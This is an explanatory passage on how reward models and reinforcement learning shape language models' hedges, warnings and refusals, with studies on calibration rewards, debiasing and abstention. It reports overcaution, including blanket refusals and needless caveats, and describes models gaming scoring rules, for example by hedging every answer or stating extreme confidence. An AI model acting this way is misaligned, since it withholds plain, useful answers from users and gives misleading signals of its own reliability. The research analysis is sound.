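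Relabelling makes caveats depend on the case only if the reward model uses the prompt. If the reward model ignored the prompt, even perfect relabelling would turn the bonus for caveats in the worked example into a penalty, as the majority votes described earlier would. Caveats would then almost disappear, including from the answers that needed them.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

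Fein and colleagues left the preference data alone and edited finished reward models. A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its hidden activation, and usually calculates the score as a weighted sum of them. Fein and colleagues recorded the activations for pairs of answers that differed only in whether they began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They subtracted the average activation for the plain answers from the average for the hedged ones and scaled the result to a length of one. This gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then replaced each activation h with

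h − α (p · h) p,

where p · h measures how far the activation points in the hedging direction and α sets how much of it to remove. In the main test α was 1, which removes all of it.

When the score is a weighted sum, this step makes the average difference in score between hedged and plain answers exactly zero across the pairs that defined the direction. The difference can still vary from case to case, so the corrected reward model will favour hedges in the right places only if that variation reflects whether a hedge is needed.

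To some extent they did. Fein and colleagues sorted questions by whether each reward model ranked the right answer first when no answer was hedged. The table shows how often the model scored the hedged version of the right answer above the plain one, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Reward model | Ranked correctly: before | Ranked correctly: after | Ranked wrongly: before | Ranked wrongly: after |
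|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 30% | 41% | 46% | 60% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 1% | 37% | 9% | 61% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 3% | 32% | 9% | 52% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 5% | 28% | 26% | 67% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 2% | 35% | 6% | 61% |

After the correction, all five models favoured the hedge on most of the questions they would have got wrong and on a minority of those they would have got right. The average gap between the two rates grew from about 11 percentage points to about 25. There were exceptions within the averages, such as on mathematics, where Skywork Qwen 8B still preferred the plain version on 61% of the questions it got wrong.

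Much of the wider gap comes from hedges no longer losing almost every time. When a reward model rarely scores a hedge higher, its rates of doing so on wrongly and correctly ranked questions can't be far apart. Odds allow a fairer comparison. For Skywork Llama 8B, the odds of the hedge scoring higher were 2.8 times as high on wrongly ranked questions as on correctly ranked ones before the correction, and 2.9 times as high afterward. For Skywork Qwen 0.6B, the ratio fell from about 8 to under 3, and for the other models it changed less. The correction therefore removed a blanket penalty that had hidden the reward models' existing ability to detect uncertainty, rather than giving them that ability.

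The results on new data look more like a change in the overall rate of hedging. Fein and colleagues found 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where the correction changed which answer a reward model preferred. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the newly preferred answers at 3.29 on average, against 2.40 for the answers they replaced. The correction therefore shifted preferences towards more uncertain answers while barely changing average accuracy.

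Removing too much can also destroy useful information. In a separate test, the researchers removed the directions for the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high". With α at 1, the correlation between a reward model's preferred label and its success rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B. With α at 1.5, it was close to zero for all five models. A developer would have to choose α separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

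The hedging correction also shrank the scores. In one Skywork model, the average score gap between good and bad answers in RewardBench 2 fell from 20.2 to 5.2. Because training depends on the score divided by β, keeping β the same would make training change the language model much less.

The method may work less well for warnings. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove a reward model's tendency to agree with the user, they couldn't separate it from useful agreement. When a user suggested the right answer to a mathematics question that the AllenAI model would have got wrong, the model agreed with the user 96% of the time before the correction and 28% afterward. A warning that names a danger also helps make an answer good, so removing a "warning direction" could remove much that a developer would want to keep.

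### Training on stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used comparisons much like matched pairs, but with confidence scores from 0 to 10 instead of worded hedges. A standard reward model gave a higher reward to the version with a high confidence score than to the one with a low score for 97% of the answers that raters had chosen and 94% of those they had rejected. They developed two corrections, both named after PPO, a learning algorithm often used in the last stage of RLHF.

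PPO-M changes the reward model before that stage:

1. Take pairs of answers that clearly differ in quality, and add an instruction to state a confidence score.
2. Make two copies of each answer, one with a random high score and one with a random low score.
3. Train the reward model to prefer the high score on the chosen answer and the low score on the rejected one.
4. Use the corrected reward model to train the language model.

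The loss in the third step is

−ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)),

where R is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The two copies in each comparison are identical except for the number, and the high number wins exactly half the time, so a reward model can improve only by judging the answer. After this training, the reward model preferred high confidence on 64% of chosen answers and 38% of rejected ones. It still told chosen from rejected answers about as well as before when they had no confidence scores.

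PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the reward during training:

1. Remove the confidence score from the answer and calculate the reward for the rest, r.
2. Keep a running average of past rewards, a, in which each new batch has a weight of 10%.
3. Rescale the stated confidence to a number s between 0 and 1, and give the model a final reward of r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5).

If the running average is 1, a reward of 3 becomes 4.6 when the model states a confidence of 9 and 1.8 when it states 2. With the same average, a reward of 0 becomes −0.8 at a confidence of 9 and 0.6 at a confidence of 2.

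This formula has two weaknesses. The final reward is linear in s, so a model does best by stating 10 if it expects an above-average reward and 0 if it expects a below-average one, even when its honest answer would be 6. The formula also compares each reward with a running average across prompts, although Bradley-Terry training leaves the overall level of scores for each prompt arbitrary. If a prompt's answers all happened to get low scores, the model would learn to sound unsure even when its answer was right.

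Leng and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested them on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows each method's average over the 24 results. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a right answer comes with higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC |
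|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.38 | 0.560 |
| Standard PPO | 0.36 | 0.555 |
| PPO with requests for confidence, reward model uncorrected | 0.39 | 0.533 |
| PPO-M | 0.31 | 0.562 |
| PPO-C | 0.30 | 0.563 |

The results support Leng and colleagues' conclusion that both corrections consistently lower calibration error, but not their conclusion that both consistently raise AUROC. Compared with standard PPO, calibration error fell in 23 of 24 cases with PPO-M and in all 24 with PPO-C. AUROC rose in only 13 and 16 cases, respectively, and its average barely changed. A model can reduce calibration error just by stating lower confidence in every answer. If it is right 60% of the time and always states 90%, its error is 0.30. If it always states 60%, its error is zero, but a reader still can't use the stated confidence to tell which answers are wrong. Most of the benefit of PPO-M and PPO-C seems to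 come from this kind of general drop in confidence, and accuracy was about the same as under standard PPO.

The comparisons worked better when Leng and colleagues trained a language model on them directly. They added the PPO-M loss to DPO and used it to further train a Mistral model that had already been through DPO. AUROC rose in all 12 tests, from an average of 0.56 to 0.63. By the earlier conversion, that is like widening the gap between a single hedge's hit rate and false-alarm rate from about 12 points to 27. Further DPO on the same data without the confidence comparisons reached only 0.57. This is the clearest evidence here that a repair can make a model's expressions of doubt depend on the case.

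Leng and colleagues didn't test replacing the numerical confidence scores with phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" and "I'm not certain", though this would be easy to do, and their models gave a score only when the prompt asked for one. The method also treats a rejected answer as a doubtful one. That makes sense for hedges, but an excellent answer about a dangerous task may need a warning, so warnings would still require preference pairs matched by how dangerous the task is.

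### Testing what the language model learns

A fix can look successful in tests of the reward model and still fail in training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this for length penalties, which developers might use to discourage unnecessary caveats. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with the Skywork Llama reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer.

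| | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 62% |

The penalty made answers shorter, but the model also became more confident, less accurate on open questions, and worse at signalling which answers were wrong. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty removed hedging, which takes up space and was already penalised by reward models, but they didn't count hedges, and they tested only one language model with one reward model. They also cite an experiment in which a length penalty left a different problem, overcautious refusals. A developer who shortens answers to remove caveats could therefore end up with false confidence or refusals.

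Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every answer, because the outcome also depends on the language model the developer then trains. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed, including the one by Fein and colleagues, came with the evidence needed to rule out these failures.

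Averages over all prompts can be misleading. One published method for correcting length bias reduced the correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation's average magnitude rose from 0.10 to 0.12. A reward model could likewise show no overall preference for caveats and still reward them on the wrong prompts.

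Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two different starting models, either by training them or by selecting among their answers, and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as quality. To test a correction for caveats, developers would also need to measure hit rates and false-alarm rates separately for hedges, warnings and disclaimers. They would also need to count refusals, because the model might start declining questions it used to answer with a caveat.

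## Rewarding a caveat only when it is warranted

A developer who edits preference data still depends on the raters' choices. For some questions, the developer can instead check whether the answer was right and score the caveat accordingly.

A simple version uses one number, t, between 0 and 1. The developer deducts 1 − t for a missing caveat, t for a superfluous one, and nothing otherwise. The two penalties add up to 1, so the earlier threshold, S / (M + S), equals t, and the developer can set it directly. Adding a caveat has the lower expected penalty when p, the chance that the answer warrants one, exceeds t. If t is 0.3, the developer deducts 0.7 for a missing caveat and 0.3 for a superfluous one.

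| Chance that the caveat is warranted | Average loss with the caveat | Average loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.294 | 0.014 |
| 15% | 0.255 | 0.105 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 50% | 0.150 | 0.350 |
| 90% | 0.030 | 0.630 |

In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, 235 needed a caveat. Under this rule, a model that added a caveat to every answer would lose 229.5 points, and a model that never added one would lose 164.5. A model that added caveats only for the group of prompts with a 90% chance of needing them would lose 44.5.

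Unlike raters' win rates, these deductions also reflect how much is at stake. The model has to estimate p, while the grader only checks afterwards whether the caveat was warranted.

### Schulman's lecture on truthfulness

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar case for hedges in a 2023 lecture. According to The Decoder, he argued that example answers can teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when, because the people who write them don't know what information the model already has. For instance, an example that gives the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo teaches a model to answer such questions if it has already learned the title, but to make titles up if it hasn't. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it scores the model's own answers.

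Goldberg (2023), in a longer version of the argument, suggested very high scores for right answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for wrong answers, and warned that this "is not easy to get right". Neither account includes numbers for hedged answers, but invented numbers show how such a scheme could work.

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Right answer, stated plainly | 1 |
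| Right answer, hedged | 0.7 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Wrong answer, hedged | −0.3 |
| Wrong answer, stated plainly | −1 |

Hedging loses 0.3 if the answer is right and saves 0.7 if it is wrong, so this is the rule above with t = 0.3. A model does best by answering plainly when it has more than a 70% chance of being right, hedging between 30% and 70%, and saying "I don't know" below 30%.

Schulman thought OpenAI's reward model at the time couldn't provide such a signal. It predicted which of two answers a rater would prefer, but not how much better that answer was, and raters often lacked the information to check a claim. Another lecture that year, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023), described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the intended result and the actual one. Scoring answers against facts removes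 some of those approximations, but only where the facts are known.

### Scores for "I don't know"

Most research on this idea has trained models to abstain by saying "I don't know" rather than to add caveats to their answers, but the incentives are similar.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama 2 7B on trivia and multiple-choice questions with two sets of scores. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. As the questions became less familiar, the model increasingly guessed if abstaining also scored −3, and increasingly abstained if abstaining scored 0. A random guess among four options averages −1.75 points, which is better than −3 but worse than 0, so in both cases the model learned the behavior that scored higher when it didn't know the answer.

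Kang and colleagues also trained models on example answers. They trained one model on trivia data that gave "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, and another on data with just as many "I don't know" answers, assigned regardless of familiarity. The first model abstained more often on unfamiliar questions, while the second abstained at about the same rate on both kinds. This is good evidence that whether a model abstains selectively depends on where these answers appear in the training data rather than how many there are.

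Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the whole field has been using scores like Kang's first set. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. They attribute confident errors partly to training and tests that reward guessing.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes changing how the main tests are scored, not just adding new tests for made-up answers. A blog post with the same title gives an example in which the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident, mistakes lose 2 points and "I don't know" scores 0. These numbers don't quite match. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k / (1 + k). A 2-point penalty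 therefore sets the threshold at 67%, and a 75% threshold needs a 3-point penalty.

Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the work as entirely theoretical. The work also concerns the opposite of the hypothesized problem, since a model that learns to guess will leave out hedges it should have included. That fits the studies in which models stated most of their errors without hedging, but it doesn't explain unnecessary warnings.

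*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable value, a, for "I don't know". Answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a) / 2, which is 50% when a is 0 and 70% when a is 0.4.

Three-way rewards don't discourage needless caveats if the grader checks only whether the answer is right. "I think it's Paris" then scores the same as "Paris", so a model could hedge every answer without lowering its score.

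### Rewards for stated confidence

One way to close that gap is to have the model state its confidence and score the number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. A right answer earns 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.36 at 0.2. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 0.9 and −0.04 at 0.2.

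The simple rule's deduction, averaged over every threshold t from 0 to 1, is half the Brier score. Suppose a model states a chance w that an answer warrants a hedge, and adds the hedge whenever w exceeds t. The average deduction is then (1 − w)² / 2 if the hedge was warranted and w² / 2 if it wasn't. Training on the Brier score therefore prepares a model for every threshold at once.

It might seem that a model could do well by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If the chance of being right is p, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then

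p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p. The proof doesn't work for every scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, another standard measure, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward only for right answers.

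| | Base model | Reward for right answers only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other sets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other sets: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other sets: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

By the earlier conversion, an AUROC of 0.69 is as informative as a single hedge whose hit rate is 38 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. When only right answers were rewarded, the model's stated confidence did not indicate at all which answers were right. PPO-M and PPO-C, which relied on raters' preferences, had mostly lowered confidence for right and wrong answers alike. RLCR also made confidence depend on the answer, probably because its reward was based on the facts.

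The model may have improved on HotpotQA partly by noticing that a paragraph was missing, which is easier than judging its own memory. That can't explain the similar AUROC on the other datasets. A separate model trained to predict whether the answers were right did almost as well on HotpotQA (0.66) but worse elsewhere (0.58).

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) analyses a similar reward and concludes that training with it reduces overconfidence by shifting probability from confident wrong answers to confident right ones that the model could already produce.

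RLCR attaches a confidence score to every answer, so a reader has to check the score to see which answers are doubtful. A developer who wanted verbal hedges could tell the model to add one whenever its confidence fell below 70%, which is the rule with t = 0.3.

### When a sensible reward leads to blanket refusal

Getting the incentives right doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to follow them. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained models that search for information before answering. With reinforcement learning from scratch, a reward of 0.05 for refusing led to refusals on 99.9% of questions. If a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, refusing should have earned a higher expected reward than answering only when the chance of being right was below 5%.

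*KARL* (2026) offers an explanation. In GRPO and similar methods, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, so refusing earns an above-average reward in those groups. The size of that reward hardly matters, because these methods usually divide each answer's difference from the average by the spread of rewards in the group. If seven of eight answers are wrong and score 0, and the eighth is a refusal that scores 0.05, the refusal is 2.65 standard deviations above the average, the same as if it had scored 0.5.

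The model therefore learns to refuse before it has learned which questions it can answer. Once every answer in a group is a refusal, the rewards are identical and the model can't learn from them. *KARL* calls this an "abstention trap" and addresses it by training in two stages. In the first, the model explores which questions it can answer, and in the second, training adjusts when it abstains. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about a related collapse under rewards that penalize errors.

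*To Answer or to Abstain* reports the opposite problem when models are trained on example answers. Tripling the share of refusals in the examples had almost no effect on how often the model refused. Models trained with 10%, 20% and 30% refusals refused 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of questions, respectively.

The same problem could arise with hedges, although none of these studies tested that. Under the scores in the invented table, a hedged wrong answer always scores higher than a plain wrong one. A model that gets most questions wrong at the start could learn to hedge every answer, even though that is a poor strategy once it can answer many of them correctly. This would lead to indiscriminate caveats even without any bias among raters.

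Developers can also reward the content of a statement of doubt. For questions that can't be answered as asked, *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a base reward for abstaining in the right format and an additional one if the model correctly explains what is missing. A model asked how long a train journey takes would earn more for pointing out that the question gives no speed than for a stock "I can't answer that". Developers could similarly give a higher reward to a caveat that states the source of doubt than to one that fits any answer.

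### A quota on hedging

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) penalizes excessive hedging directly. It trains a model to write long descriptions of images, a task in which the model can avoid mistakes by writing "possibly red" or "a cat or a dog". The penalty uses a list of such expressions and works as follows:

1. Count the hedges in the description.
2. Allow one free hedge for every 90 words, rounding down.
3. Multiply the reward by exp(−0.1), or about 0.905, for each hedge beyond that.

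A 200-word description can include two hedges without losing any reward. With four hedges, its reward falls to 82% of what it would otherwise have been, and with seven, to 61%.

The trained model used 1.75 hedges per 100 words without the penalty and 0.89 with it, just below the free allowance of about 1.1. The average number of false claims per description fell from 1.60 to 1.52, and the number of missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80, so the penalty removed many hedges with little change in accuracy. That suggests many of them were unnecessary, but the study didn't check which ones had disappeared.

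A quota can't distinguish warranted hedges from unwarranted ones. If a photograph shows a clearly red car with its number plate hidden by fog, one description might hedge about the plate, while another hedges about the colour and invents a plate number. Each has one hedge, so the quota treats them alike. An honest description of a very foggy scene might need six hedges in 180 words, and would lose a third of its reward for them. The quota also rises with length, so a model can add another hedge without penalty by writing 90 more words. And a search for words such as "around" can count a fence around a house as a hedge.

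*ClaimDiff-RL* makes hedging depend on the image through a separate instruction to the AI judge that compares each description with the picture. The judge is instructed to count a vague claim as an error if the image clearly shows the answer, but to accept it if the image is unclear. This is close to the simple rule, with the image as the answer key. The quota is a safeguard against hedges that the judge lets through.

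### Deciding whether a warning was needed

An answer key can show whether a factual hedge is warranted. Even this check becomes difficult for long answers, which often mix true and false claims. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, considers checks by experts or by models with web search too slow and expensive for large-scale reinforcement learning.

Warnings are even harder to grade, because no answer key shows which ones were needed. If someone reads a warning about mixing bleach with other cleaners and comes to no harm, the warning may have worked, or the person may never have intended to mix anything. Developers rarely learn what happened, so someone has to judge the risk in advance.

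Experts could make that judgment by rating whether a prompt warrants a particular warning, but their mistakes would affect more than the accuracy of the scores. Suppose each rating has the same chance e of being wrong in either direction. A warning with a true chance p of being needed then appears needed with a chance of

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

The model compares this figure with t, so its real threshold becomes (t − e) / (1 − 2e). With t = 0.3 and ratings that are wrong 20% of the time, the threshold falls from 30% to 17%. If the ratings are wrong 30% of the time, it falls to zero, and the model does best to add the warning to every answer that has any chance of needing it. Unreliable ratings and a moderate imbalance in penalties can therefore together produce the blanket warnings that the hypothesis predicts.

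A developer who knew the error rate could compensate for it. If the rate is 20%, setting t to 0.38 restores the intended threshold of 30%. This works only if errors are equally common in both directions, but experts who fear blame for an accident may err mostly towards warning.

The audit of AI judges in *ClaimDiff-RL* gives some idea of how reliable such labels might be. Human experts agreed with about 87% of roughly 300 labels from Gemini 3 Pro. If the errors were evenly spread, a threshold of 30% would become 23%. Gemini and GPT-5.2 agreed more about false claims (a correlation of 0.54) than about missing facts (0.33). Gemini also found about half as many missing facts when it had no reference description. A missing warning is also an omission, so graders might overlook it unless they have a list of the dangers in each case.

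Ratings should also reflect how bad the harm would be. A fixed t treats a stained worktop like a poisoning. If the developer multiplies the deduction for a missing warning by a severity s, the threshold becomes

t / (t + s(1 − t)).

With t = 0.3, a harm ten times as severe as the standard one warrants a warning if its probability is above 4%, while a harm one-tenth as severe warrants one only if its probability is above 81%. Graders would need to rate severity case by case, because assigning high severity to every medical question would bring back warnings on all of them.

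*ClaimDiff-RL* shows how sensitive a model can be to these weights. Its judge grades false claims as major errors and missing facts as medium ones. The table shows the results of weighting these two errors differently, before adding the penalty for hedges.

| Weight of a medium error | Weight of a major error | False claims per description | Missing facts per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
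| 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

The last pair of weights penalizes a false claim only a third more than a missing fact, yet the model made 39% fewer false claims and left out 88% more facts. The experiment was on descriptions, not warnings, but it is direct evidence that a modest imbalance in penalties can change what a model writes.

Pairs of risky and harmless prompts would make the judgment easier. Experts may disagree about how dangerous ibuprofen is but agree that the warning about bleeding matters more for someone on warfarin. The pairs need careful weighting, however, because half of the prompts warrant the warning. With t = 0.3, always warning would lose 0.3 points per pair and never warning would lose 0.7, so a model that couldn't tell the prompts apart would learn to warn every time. If only one in ten real users needed the warning, the developer could count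 each harmless prompt nine times. Always warning would then lose 0.27 points per weighted prompt, and never warning would lose 0.07.

None of the training studies above applied these methods to safety warnings. The best results so far, such as those of Damani and colleagues, come from questions with known answers, where unnecessary warnings are least likely to be the problem.

### What developers' written rules require

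Two companies have published documents on how their models should behave, and both address caveats. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The invented scores above follow the same order.

A researcher can test a model's answers, or a reward model's scores, against that ranking wherever the right answer is known. But the ranking doesn't determine how often to hedge, because very different scores can follow OpenAI's order. If hedging a right answer loses 0.01 points and hedging a wrong one saves 0.99, a model should hedge when its chance of error is above 1%. With those numbers swapped, it should hedge only above 99%. A 2025 revision added a rule of thumb that the model should mention uncertainty when that would, or should,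 affect what the user does. Researchers could test whether a hedge would affect what people do by showing them the same answer with and without it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists needless caveats among the familiar faults of excessive caution. It also calls for calibrated confidence, which researchers can measure on factual questions. It doesn't define when a warning is needless, but it suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the best response for them as a group. The share of those people who need the warning is p in the simple rule. To turn this exercise into a test, Anthropic would have to estimate p for a set of prompts and choose a value for t, and the constitution gives neither.
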